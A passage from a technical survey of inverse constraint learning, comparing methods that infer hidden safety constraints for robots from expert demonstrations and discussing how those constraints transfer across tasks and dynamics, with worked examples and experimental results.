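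$$n_{\text{correction}}=\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{cost}}=\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for the cost function equals 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The number $\sigma$ also grows if some forbidden action earns only slightly more than the expert's, because the learner then struggles to tell whether that action earns more or less than the expert's. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a cost must take more data, although the experiments also suggested that it does.

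The argument about transfer starts with a cost limit of zero, where no policy may ever take a forbidden action. Yue and colleagues prove that the learned cost function then keeps the agent away from any state-action pair that is forbidden and tempting in both the old and new environments. This follows almost immediately, because such a pair has a positive cost and any positive cost exceeds the limit.

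This guarantee doesn't cover rules that the first task gave the robot no reason to break. Under the third condition above, an action that was forbidden but unrewarding in the old environment does not get a higher cost. If the robot had no reward for approaching the stove during the demonstrations, the learned constraint may not keep it away when a later task rewards going there.

Yue and colleagues give conditions under which an agent that relies on a correction becomes unsafe. The correction gives the expert's action a higher value than the forbidden one by some margin. Changes in the rewards, dynamics and policy all shift these values, and the agent breaks the rule if the shifts favour the forbidden action by more than the margin.

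The worked example is a grid two cells wide and five long, with a discount factor of 0.7 and a goal worth 10 points. The direct path runs through a forbidden cell. A correction of −3 on that cell is enough to explain the expert's detour, because it lowers the value of the direct path to 1.9, below the detour's 2.4. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 points and moves from some cells are less reliable. With the same correction, the detour is worth 4.0 and the direct path 6.8, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell.

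A correction of −7 would have explained the expert's behavior equally well, and by the same arithmetic it would have kept the agent on the detour. The example therefore shows only that an acceptable correction can fail. But the learner cannot determine that it needs −7, and a sufficiently valuable goal would draw the agent off the detour even with that correction.

In four larger grids, the goal was worth 1 point during training and between 2 and 15 after transfer, and random moves became twice as common. The corrections were faster to learn and worked well in training, but they led to violations in all four new environments. With the learned costs, the agent committed no violations and earned about as much as the expert. Yue and colleagues found a similar result for a simulated running robot after a much smaller change, multiplying the reward by 1.1 and adding slight noise to the robot's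 observations. They used only three random seeds in each case. For the robot, they learned the correction with the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, without the changes that had improved it most.

### When the limit is above zero

A limit above zero weakens the case for learned costs. In one grid with a small positive limit, a correction learned with a goal worth 1 point stayed safe when the goal was worth up to 1.4 points, but failed from 1.6. The learned cost stayed safe up to 2 points, the largest value tested. New rewards don't change the cost a policy accumulates, but new dynamics can.

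In an example from Yue and colleagues, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting. The expert avoids the cell, and a learned cost of 0.85 explains this. If the step towards the cell later succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected cost of trying is 0.765 under the learned cost, which is within the limit, but 0.9 under the true cost. The agent therefore tries the step and breaks the real constraint. The demonstrations showed only that the cost was above 0.8, just as they show only that a penalty was large enough when a reward is learned.

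Their theory for positive limits also requires an expert who never randomises, which excludes the opening example. The expert in that example takes both A and B, so the first of the three conditions would require A and B to have the same cost, and the true cost function would not meet that condition.

A last theorem bounds the reward the agent loses after transfer, assuming a limit of zero and the same true constraint in both environments. It adapts Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for a single expert, which depends on the larger of two terms. One term now combines the difference between the dynamics with the error in the learned cost. The other is proportional to the loss that the learned cost would cause with the new reward under the old dynamics. A learner that has seen only the old task cannot check whether that loss is small.

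### Where the two sides actually disagree

Yue and colleagues' experiments keep the learned correction at a fixed weight, while Hugessen and colleagues recommend turning it back into a constraint and finding a new weight. These two uses give different results in the opening example, where training without a multiplier gives a learned cost of 1 for action A. Subtracting that cost from the new reward at the fixed weight leads the agent to take A every time. Using it as a constraint, with the expert's average of 0.5 as the limit, gives the equal mixture. The failures that Yue and colleagues report are therefore evidence against fixed penalties, but little evidence against the simplified training method.

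Converting a correction into a constraint can still go wrong. A learner can explain the expert's detour equally well by penalizing the forbidden cell or by adding a bonus along the detour, but with a limit of zero, the bonus gives the designer nothing to forbid. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by pushing the learned cost to be non-negative, so that it can only discourage behavior. Yue and colleagues did not restrict their corrections this way, and the maps they learned contain both positive and negative values.

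For a rule that should hold across tasks, the evidence therefore favours using the learned function as a constraint with an adjustable weight. There is much less evidence on whether the training itself needs a separate constraint level.

### Learning constraints without unsafe data

To discover what is forbidden, the learner in the methods so far has to try high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided, and some of these attempts will violate the constraint before the learner has learned it. This is harmless in a good simulator but might cause harm on a real robot. Methods that learn from stored data avoid these attempts, but only by relying on records of others violating the constraint.

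Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace these attempts with imagined ones. Their method knows the reward and has only safe demonstrations:

1. It fits a neural model of the dynamics to the expert's recorded steps.
2. It takes stretches of 24 consecutive steps from the demonstrations, adds random noise to the expert's actions, and uses the model to predict where the altered actions would lead. It makes 64 altered versions of each stretch.
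3. It adds up the discounted reward of each version, plus an estimate of the value of the state where it ends. The expert's own actions, run through the same model, serve as the baseline.
4. It keeps the versions that score higher than the baseline and trains the cost network to treat them as violations.

The estimate in the third step is there because an altered run might collect more reward for 24 steps and end up somewhere hopeless.

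Zhang and colleagues prove that the selection rule is correct when the expert is optimal among all safe policies and the model and value estimates are exact. If an altered run scored higher than the expert without breaking the constraint, the expert could have earned more by following it and then continuing in the best safe way. That contradicts the expert's optimality, so any higher-scoring altered run must break the constraint somewhere.

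The demonstrations supply a second kind of evidence through the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the optimum of a constrained problem. At such an optimum, any small change that would increase the reward must run into a constraint. For a state $x$, an action $u$, the learned cost $\hat c$ and the learned dynamics $\hat f$, the method tries to achieve

$$-\nabla r(x,u)+\lambda\,\nabla\hat c(x,u)+\nabla\big(\nu^{\top}\hat f(x,u)\big)\approx0$$

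at every step the expert took. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the pressure of the constraint, and $\nu$ accounts for effects on the next state. Where the expert passed up an easy gain, the equation can hold only if the learned cost rises in that direction. The exact conditions link all the steps of a run, but that version was numerically unstable, so the method treats each step separately.

If the designer knows the form of the constraint and is missing only a number, these conditions can be enough to find it without imagined runs. Zhang and colleagues used one demonstration each to recover the position of an invisible wall for a running robot as −2.98 (the true value was −3) and the exact size of an obstacle for a simulated quadcopter. For a four-legged robot, whose demonstrations were further from optimal, they got −2.05 instead of −3.

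### How well the imagined violations work

In four mazes with hidden obstacles, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the true and predicted unsafe areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that is also given data that may contain violations. Agents that planned routes with the learned maps spent 4–9% of their time in unsafe areas, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, agents spent up to 6% of their time there because they cut corners.

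The next test used five simulated robots. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the robot broke the constraint.

| Robot and hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Imagined violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

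The second ant and the hopper also earned more reward than with ICSDICE, while the other three gave up some reward for safety. The constraints were learned from safe data alone, but to compare the methods on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues trained every policy on a further 200,000 steps of mediocre behaviour, some of it unsafe. They used the learned constraint to filter out steps that looked like violations. The results therefore do not show that a robot can learn to act well from data collected without any violations.

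Zhang and colleagues checked the selection rule against the true constraints. Between 92% and 100% of the selected runs contained a violation, depending on the robot. For Half-Cheetah, no run broke the constraint at its first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last, because the robot needs time to reach the forbidden area. Methods that look only one step ahead would miss such constraints.

The two sources of evidence also lead to opposite errors. A network trained only on imagined violations ranked safe and unsafe states well but rejected every step in a test dataset, so robots that used it earned almost no reward. A network trained only on the optimality conditions was too permissive for four of the five robots. The imagined violations show which directions are dangerous, and the expert's data help place the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

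The method needs the reward's exact slope as well as its value. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to predict it, violations for Half-Cheetah rose from 54 to 134 steps. Training the network to match the slopes too reduced violations to 51 steps, but this requires the true reward. The dynamics model is another weak point, because it was trained only on the expert's behaviour. The added noise pushes most components of the altered actions to their limits, so a run that begins in a familiar state can soon reach unfamiliar ones, where the model's predictions are unreliable.

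The proof also assumes that the expert always chooses the safe behavior with the highest reward. If a person takes a longer route because they don't know about a safe shortcut, the method calculates that the shortcut would earn more reward and learns to forbid it.

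## How do demonstrations of several tasks reveal a shared constraint?

A learner that sees demonstrations of only one task may infer prohibitions that don't exist, and demonstrations of other tasks can correct them. For example, a robot that has only watched an expert carry plates may treat the balcony as off limits until it sees the expert water the plants there.

Demonstrations of other tasks can also confirm that a prohibition is real. An expert who walks round the rug on the way to the kitchen might like the hall. But if experts with a dozen different destinations all go out of their way to avoid the same rug, a shared rule explains this better than a dozen separate preferences.

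### Cheaper paths that the expert did not take

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks. Their learner knows the dynamics, the start and goal of each task, and what the expert is trying to minimise, such as path length. If the expert took the shortest safe path, for example, every shorter path between the same two points must break the constraint somewhere.

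The method finds such paths by random search. It starts from the demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of possible paths, and moves a random distance in that direction while obeying the dynamics and staying below the expert's cost. It then repeats this from the new path. Next, it divides the space into cells and looks for a map $\mathcal{O}$ that marks each cell $z$ as safe (0) or unsafe (1), so that

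$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}}\mathcal{O}(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper path}}\mathcal{O}(z)\ge1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper path. To find out whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the method marks it as safe and checks whether any map still meets all the conditions. If no map does, the cell must be unsafe.

When an expert passes up a path with higher reward, this shows only that at least one of the path's cells is unsafe. Suppose a shortcut crosses five cells that the expert avoided in one task. If the expert crosses four of them in other tasks, the fifth must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues get a similar effect from a single demonstration by changing one point of the path at a time, so that only the new point can be unsafe.

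A 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe area illustrates this. Before any demonstrations, about 34 million maps are possible. The table shows how many remain after demonstrations of up to four tasks.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the expert's paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three maps differ in two cells. No task has a shorter path that crosses only one of those cells, so more demonstrations would not show which map is correct.

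Chou and colleagues also prove that the learner can be certain only about a thin outer layer of the unsafe area, no thicker than the distance the system can move in one step. A path can't reach the interior without first landing in this layer, so an interior point is never the only possible reason the path is unsafe. Long straight walls are also hard to learn. If the expert walks straight along one, no shorter path exists, so the learner can't infer the wall from the demonstration.

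People rarely take the lowest-cost path. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the driver's path. The assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily to zero as its cost rose from 90% to 100% of the driver's. The learned map had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

### One constraint for many policies

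Random search over whole paths becomes impractical for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds and a thousand steps per run. Kim and colleagues replace it with reinforcement learning, which finds high-reward behaviour without sampling every alternative. Their multi-task method is a game between $K$ policies, one for each task, and a single cost function $c$ that applies to all of them:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K>0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\Delta_i(r_i)-\lambda_i\,\Delta_i(c)\big].$$

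Here $\Delta_i(f)$ is the average total of $f$ that the expert in task $i$ collects, minus the average total that the learner's policy $\pi_i$ collects. Each task has its own known reward $r_i$ and multiplier $\lambda_i$. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps only those candidate cost functions under which every expert's average total cost is zero or less. Costs can be negative.
2. For each task, it trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its own average cost at or below zero.
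3. It pools the behaviour of all the policies and all the experts, and chooses the cost function that best separates the two groups over all rounds so far. A regularisation term prevents abrupt changes.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, then returns the cost function that performs best on data held back from training.

In a single task, the limit on cost is the expert's cost. A new task has no expert to set this limit, so the multi-task version fixes it at zero.

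Pooling demonstrations from several tasks makes false prohibitions less likely. If the cost function assigns a high cost to the balcony, the learned policy for watering plants has to avoid it, while the expert keeps going there. The expert then visits the balcony more than the learner does, so the next update lowers the balcony's cost.

Kim and colleagues compared their single-task method with an adaptation of Chou and colleagues' approach on a simulated ant. For a hidden speed limit of 0.75, their method had an error of 0.006 after ten rounds, compared with 0.246 for the adaptation. For a limit on the ant's position, the errors were 0.000 and 0.311. The adaptation estimated the constraint only once, and Kim and colleagues' method had an error of 0.249 on the speed limit after its first round, so its advantage there came from repeating the process. In both tests, Kim and colleagues also gave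 the learner the quantities the constraint involved and specified that it was linear in them.

### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues first give a geometric condition for identifying the constraint. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and the constraint is a flat boundary between safe and unsafe points. Enough points on the boundary fix its position, just as three points fix a plane. The condition requires $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ distinct optimal experts, one for each pair of state and action, none of whom behaves like a mixture of the others. Each expert must also be able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint, because an expert whose preferred behaviour is already safe gives no information about where the boundary lies.

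A grid of 100 cells with five actions would need 500 such experts. Kim and colleagues call the condition strong. It also requires experts to take each available action at least some of the time, which optimal experts rarely do.

Even then, the cost function is not unique, contrary to their lemma. Every policy's occupancies have the same sum, so adding a constant to all costs raises every policy's total by the same amount. Potential shaping has the same effect. The demonstrations can at best identify the boundary between safe and unsafe policies, which is enough to act safely in the same environment.

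The second condition is statistical and much weaker. It assumes that the demonstrated tasks and all future tasks come independently from the same distribution. The learner then needs accurate costs only where those tasks are likely to tempt it. For runs of $T$ steps and a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate cost functions, a sufficient number of tasks is of order

$$\frac{T^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}.$$

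With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the cost functions the algorithm finds then leads to policies that, averaged over tasks, exceed the experts' true cost by at most $(\bar\epsilon+3\epsilon)T$ and fall short of their reward by at most $2\epsilon T$. Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the error left by the training game, and this error shrinks with more rounds.

Part of the proof shows how demonstrations from varied tasks rule out overly cautious constraints. If a candidate constraint forbids what experts do in many tasks, the sample will probably include at least one of those tasks, which rules out the candidate. With 1,000 candidates, the paper's bound implies that 530 tasks are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, every candidate that forbids the expert's behaviour in more than 10% of tasks.

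The guarantee holds only on average across tasks, so a robot can meet it while seriously breaking the rule in a rare task. It also doesn't apply to tasks from outside the distribution. If no household in the sample asks for cooking, the learned constraint may not cover use of the stove.

### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested joint learning with a simulated ant in a maze. The ant starts at one of two places on the left and has to reach one of ten goals on the right. Each goal is a separate task. The ant can walk through the walls, but doing so has a true cost of 1 per step. The learner received demonstrations for all ten goals and never trained in the real maze.

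A constraint learned from a single goal contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed. A corridor that only one task uses looks forbidden in the other nine, so either method tends to close it. Kim and colleagues do not report results for the minimum, which would forbid a place only if all ten constraints did.

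When the learner used the demonstrations together, its policies matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks after one round. Over further rounds, the learned constraint came to resemble the real maze. The demonstrations covered all ten of these goals, so the only evidence that the constraint would work for new goals is the statistical theorem and this resemblance. Kim and colleagues used one maze and three random seeds.

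### Mixtures of safe behaviour

The methods of Kim and colleagues and of Chou and colleagues require knowing what each expert was trying to achieve. Lindner and colleagues drop this requirement. They assume that every expert is safe under the same constraints and that the costs are weighted sums of known features. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, a policy's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are its average discounted totals of those features.

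If two policies both satisfy a limit on average cost, then so does any mixture of them, since the average of two numbers below a limit is also below it. This suggests the following safe set, built from the demonstrated policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$:

$$S=\Big\{\pi\,:\;\mu(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mu(\pi_i),\;\;w_i\ge0,\;\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1\Big\}.$$

The convex hull of the demonstrations is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Every policy in it is safe, even if the experts are not optimal. Each flat face of the hull defines a linear cost function with a limit. The algorithm computes these faces and passes them, with the reward for the new task, to any standard method for constrained reinforcement learning.

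Suppose the two features are the minutes a driver spends speeding each day and the minutes spent too close to the car in front. One driver does neither, a second speeds for 4 minutes and follows too closely for 1, and a third speeds for 1 minute and follows too closely for 4. The hull is a triangle with these three points as corners.

| Speeding | Too close | What the demonstrations imply |
|---|---|---|
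| 2.5 | 2.5 | Safe |
| 4 | 4 | Unknown |
| 8 | 1 | Unsafe, if the second driver is optimal |

The behavior in the first row is safe because a car could drive like the second driver on half the days and like the third on the other half. The guarantee also covers a car that speeds for 2.5 minutes and follows too closely for 2.5 minutes every day, although nobody demonstrated that combination.

Two rules fit the demonstrations. The behaviour in the second row is safe if each total has its own limit of 4, but unsafe if the two totals together may not exceed 5.

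The third row depends on an additional argument by Lindner and colleagues, which assumes that experts are optimal and that their rewards are linear in the features. The second driver's behaviour must score at least as highly under that driver's own reward as the other two drivers' behaviours do. Eight minutes of speeding and one of close following lies further from those two behaviours, in a direction that must also increase this reward, so the second driver would have chosen it if the rules allowed it. The argument does not cover the case where the second driver is indifferent between all three behaviours.

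With a limited number of recordings, the learner has to estimate the feature totals, so the guarantee allows a small violation that shrinks as more recordings are added. Lindner and colleagues also describe a stricter version that accounts for the uncertainty in every estimate, but its safe set can be empty.

Whether the safe set is large enough to be useful depends on how varied the experts are. An optimal expert with a linear reward can always do as well as possible at a corner of the true safe set. Once the demonstrations include the corner that is best for a new task, the learner can perform that task as well as any safe agent. If the true safe set has $m$ corners and rewards come from a fixed distribution, this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

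$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/m)}{\log(1-\delta/m)}$$

demonstrated tasks, apart from some degenerate cases. For 20 corners and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 2,400 tasks. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features, so a long list of features makes the method much more demanding.

### Tests on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested the convex method on grids of 10 by 10 cells, with 20 goal cells and limits on how often the agent could visit ten other cells. They measured performance with the original goals, with new goals, and after removing the random moves that occurred 20% of the time during the demonstrations. The method was safe in all three tests and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning that added a learned penalty to the new reward broke the limits, even the one that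 was given every expert's true reward.

An idealised imitation method, which stored the experts' policies and picked the best one for each new reward, did exactly as well as the convex method in the first two tests. The two methods tied because the grid tests used the occupancies themselves as features. With features this detailed, every policy in the hull is equivalent to a mixture of demonstrated policies, and no mixture earns more reward than the best policy in it. The stored policies became unsafe only after the change in movement.

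The second set of tests used a simulated four-way intersection. The constraints allowed the car to be speeding in at most 20% of steps, too close to another car in 20%, off the road in 10% and in a collision in 5%. The demonstrators had different destinations and different preferences about speed and steering.

In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, but the new task was to go straight. In another, the surrounding cars kept a long distance during the demonstrations but a short one during testing. The convex method obeyed the limits in both tests and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, which the rewards also discouraged, but it ignored the limits on speed and distance when these conflicted with the task. Imitation couldn't go straight because nobody had demonstrated that, and it became unsafe when the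 surrounding drivers were aggressive.

With few demonstrations, the search sometimes found no policy inside the safe set. The car then stopped before the intersection, which was safe but gave no reward. Lindner and colleagues also made the learning problem a great deal easier by specifying that only speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road mattered, so the learner had to learn only how much of each was acceptable. If they had included all nine available features, one of which recorded whether the car went straight, the hull of left and right turns would have excluded going straight.

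### Can a learner safely go beyond the demonstrations?

Kim and colleagues object that the convex method makes the learner "simply replay previous expert behavior", so it may do very badly on a new task. This is true of the grids, where the safe set contained only mixtures of what the experts did, but not of the intersection, where the car drove straight after demonstrations of only turns. How far the method generalises depends on the features. With a short list of features, many new ways of driving have the same totals, but if the list omits something dangerous, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

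Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, some constraint forbids it and still explains all the demonstrations. The simplest such constraint allows only the policies in the hull.

Knowing the experts' rewards doesn't change this. If an expert's behaviour is the best that the true constraint allows, it is also the best in the hull, because the hull is a subset of what the constraint allows. A constraint that allows only the hull therefore fits the demonstrations whatever the rewards are. With known rewards, Chou and colleagues' method can infer that behaviour is forbidden if it would have earned the experts more reward, but it can't infer that untried behaviour is safe.

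Kim and colleagues' method can identify more behavior as safe because it assumes a limited set of plausible constraints that includes the true one. In the driving example, suppose the learner assumes that speeding and close following have separate limits. If it is right, both limits must be at least 4, so a total of 4 for each is certainly safe, even though it lies outside the triangle. If the real rule is instead a combined limit of 5, the learner would confidently break it with a combined total of 8.

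The two results are therefore compatible. The convex method needlessly rules out safe behavior when designers have good reason to believe the constraint takes a particular form. Without such a reason, going beyond the hull is risky, and Kim and colleagues' guarantee limits the harm only on average over familiar tasks. The risk is harder to judge with a neural network, because nobody has written down which constraints it is likely to learn.

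### Unlabelled experts and better demonstrations

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to learn shared constraints and individual preferences together from a mixed set of demonstrations, without being told which expert produced which. The designer chooses the number of types of expert. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each type.
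2. It updates each type's reward weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
3. It considers forbidding each cell that no expert visited, and adds the prohibition that makes the whole dataset most likely. It stops when the improvement becomes too small.

The method was tested on small grids with twenty demonstrations, ten from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Both experts had to avoid water. The method's mean squared error in the map of forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert and a known reward. Separating the two types contributed little to this improvement. In 50 repetitions, the error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

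The algorithm also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither expert had needed to enter them. The two experts had different preferences, but both were heading for the same corner, so their demonstrations were too few and too similar to cover even a 6-by-6 grid.

A designer can deliberately seek varied demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) lets the learner choose the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the expert's path will reduce the learner's uncertainty about the constraint. It builds on later work by Chou and colleagues that represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) plans the variety in advance for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For every example task, it collects some demonstrations where the unsafe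 region affects the best path and some where it does not. Comparing the two should help separate the task's reward from the constraint.

The method of Zhang and colleagues, with its imagined violations, extends Chou's original approach to unknown dynamics.

Kim and colleagues' method is also used to build safety filters, which change a controller's commands only when they would lead somewhere unsafe. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) first learn a constraint from safe demonstrations. They then use it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train the filter on those labels. The table compares their filter's collision rates with those of a filter trained on the true labels.

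| Simulated system | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadcopter | 17.1% | 1.5% |

A slower version of the training reduced the quadcopter's collision rate to 9.3%. With two earlier methods that learn filters from demonstrations, it crashed in 66% and 75% of runs. Yang and Sibai describe how to extend their algorithm to several tasks but test it on only one task per system. As a result, the point robot's learned constraint also forbids regions far from the obstacle, where the expert never went.

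*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that an ideal multi-task learner infers a constraint that excludes every state from which the system can no longer avoid failure. Which states these are depends on the system's dynamics.

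## Does a learned constraint hold when the dynamics change?

A car heading for a wall at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 m/s². A truck at the same speed that slows by only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres. Both drivers follow the same rule of not hitting the wall, but at 20 m/s a careful car driver stays at least 25 metres away from it and a careful truck driver at least 50. The learner's only data are the combinations of speed and distance each driver avoids, so it learns a different constraint from each.

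### Failure and inevitable failure

Control engineers have names for the two things that the learner could be recovering. The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as having hit the wall. The inevitable-failure set, or backward reachable tube, also contains every state from which it is too late to avoid failure:

$$\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{F})=\{s:\text{ whatever the policy, some disturbance leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{F}\}.$$

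A disturbance is anything outside the driver's control, such as wind. With no disturbances, at speed $v$, the car's inevitable-failure set contains every distance below $v^2/16$, and the truck's contains every distance below $v^2/8$. The wall is in the same place for both vehicles, so the true rule is the same, as Yue and colleagues' transfer theorem requires, but the inevitable-failure sets differ.

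Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{F})$. They first show that demonstrations cannot distinguish $\mathcal{F}$ from $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{F})$. If an expert earns as much reward as possible without ever entering $\mathcal{F}$, forbidding all of $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{F})$ leaves the expert's best policies unchanged. The expert was already avoiding $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{F})$, because any policy that entered it would fail later, and any policy that avoids $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{F})$ also avoids $\mathcal{F}$, which lies inside it.

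They then show which set the learner ends up with, using an ideal version of Kim and colleagues' algorithm and an entropy-regularised expert:

1. The learner starts with no constraint. Its noisy policy visits every state with some probability.
2. The expert's noisy policy visits every state outside $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{F})$ with some probability, and never enters $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{F})$.
3. The learner trains a classifier to tell its own states from the expert's. If $\rho_L$ and $\rho_E$ are the learner's and the expert's rates of visiting a state, the best possible classifier gives that state the cost

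$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

This cost is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, so one round is enough to recover the inevitable-failure set. But real experts leave many safe states unvisited, so the formula would forbid those too. Qadri and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations from many tasks, which together cover more of the safe states.

The proof requires recordings to continue until any unavoidable failure occurs. If they stopped after a fixed time, an expert could end one at full speed 10 metres from the wall without having broken the rule. The definition also assumes the worst possible disturbance. On a calm day, an expert may safely pass through states where a gust would have caused a crash, and the learned unsafe set will then be too small for a windy day.

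### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle of radius 1. The car cruised at a speed of 0.6, and wind could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5, which let it reverse at 0.9. A sluggish version could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at no more than 0.1, too slowly to resist the wind. The sluggish version was also more limited in how it could turn.

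For each version, they computed the true inevitable-failure set on a grid of 8 million cells and ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on demonstrations with about 200 start-goal pairs. The constraint learned for the agile car looked much like the obstacle, while the one for the sluggish car was larger and resembled that car's computed inevitable-failure set. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations covered poorly.

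The difference was easy to miss in earlier experiments because they often used agile robots. Yang and Sibai note that their point robot can stop anywhere, so its two sets are identical. Their inverted pendulum can't stop so easily, and the constraint learned from it also marked states that lead to failure later.

### Moving a constraint from one vehicle to another

A truck could use the car's constraint as a simple check on its current state. At 30 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, the truck passes the check and drives on. At 25 metres it fails the check and brakes as hard as it can, but it still hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

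The result is different if a new policy is trained for the truck and must respect the car's constraint at every moment until the truck stops. As the truck brakes, the distance left shrinks faster than the car's stopping distance at the truck's current speed. A truck that begins braking at 30 metres therefore enters the car's forbidden region after 10 metres. It can stay out only by beginning to brake at 50 metres, which is correct for a truck. This works only if the simulator models the truck accurately. If it gave the truck the car's brakes, training would again produce a policy that crashes.

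Qadri and colleagues consider only retrained policies. They conclude that a constraint from a perfectly agile system transfers without loss, but that one from a moderately agile system would make a sluggish system too cautious. The second conclusion contradicts their assumption that the sluggish system's inevitable-failure set contains the agile system's. From any state where the sluggish system can still avoid failure, it can do so while staying outside its own inevitable-failure set, and therefore outside the smaller one. The borrowed constraint therefore doesn't make the sluggish system too cautious, just as the car's constraint doesn't make a retrained truck too cautious.

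Transferring the constraint from the truck to the car does cause needless caution. The constraint forbids a car at 20 m/s from being between 25 and 50 metres from the wall, although the car could still stop in time. Retraining can't help, because the constraint itself rules out those states. The car has to brake half as hard from twice as far away, which adds 1.25 seconds to its approach. If it starts at 20 m/s and 40 metres from the wall, no policy satisfies the constraint.

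All of this follows from the definitions. Qadri and colleagues did not train policies with constraints borrowed from another system.

### When the larger set speeds up learning

For new tasks with the same dynamics, the inevitable-failure set is more useful to learn than the failure set. A learner given only the failure set gets its first penalty at the wall, 1.25 seconds after its last chance to brake, and has to work out which earlier action was the mistake. With the inevitable-failure set, it gets the penalty as soon as it misses that chance, and it has fewer policies to search.

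Looking one step ahead is also enough, because from any state outside the set, at least one action keeps the system outside, whatever the disturbance. Yang and Sibai build their safety filters on this property. Computing the set exactly soon becomes impractical as state variables are added. A fourth variable would have increased the grid in the car experiment from 8 million cells to 1.6 billion. Inverse constraint learning can approximate the set without a description of the failure set.

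Qadri and colleagues compare learning the inevitable-failure set to learning a value function instead of a reward. A value function makes it easy to find a good policy, but it depends on the old dynamics. They argue that learning with the inevitable-failure set should take fewer samples, but they did not measure the reduction.

### Recovering the failure set itself

To remove the influence of the dynamics, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and learning a constraint from each. The combined constraint would forbid only the states that every learned constraint forbids. It would still forbid every failure state, because each system's inevitable-failure set contains the failure set.

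The overlap contains fewer additional states when the systems are more agile. For the car and the truck, it is the car's forbidden region, which at 20 m/s still extends 25 metres from the wall. Adding a vehicle that brakes at 40 m/s² would reduce this to 5 metres. Combining systems with different strengths can make the overlap smaller than any one system's forbidden region. If one vehicle brakes well and another steers well, the overlap excludes any state that either could escape.

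The proposal is untested, and learning errors would make it risky. If even one constraint wrongly marks part of the wall as safe, that part drops out of the overlap. If each of ten constraints independently missed a random 2% of the failure set, the overlap would miss about 18% of it.

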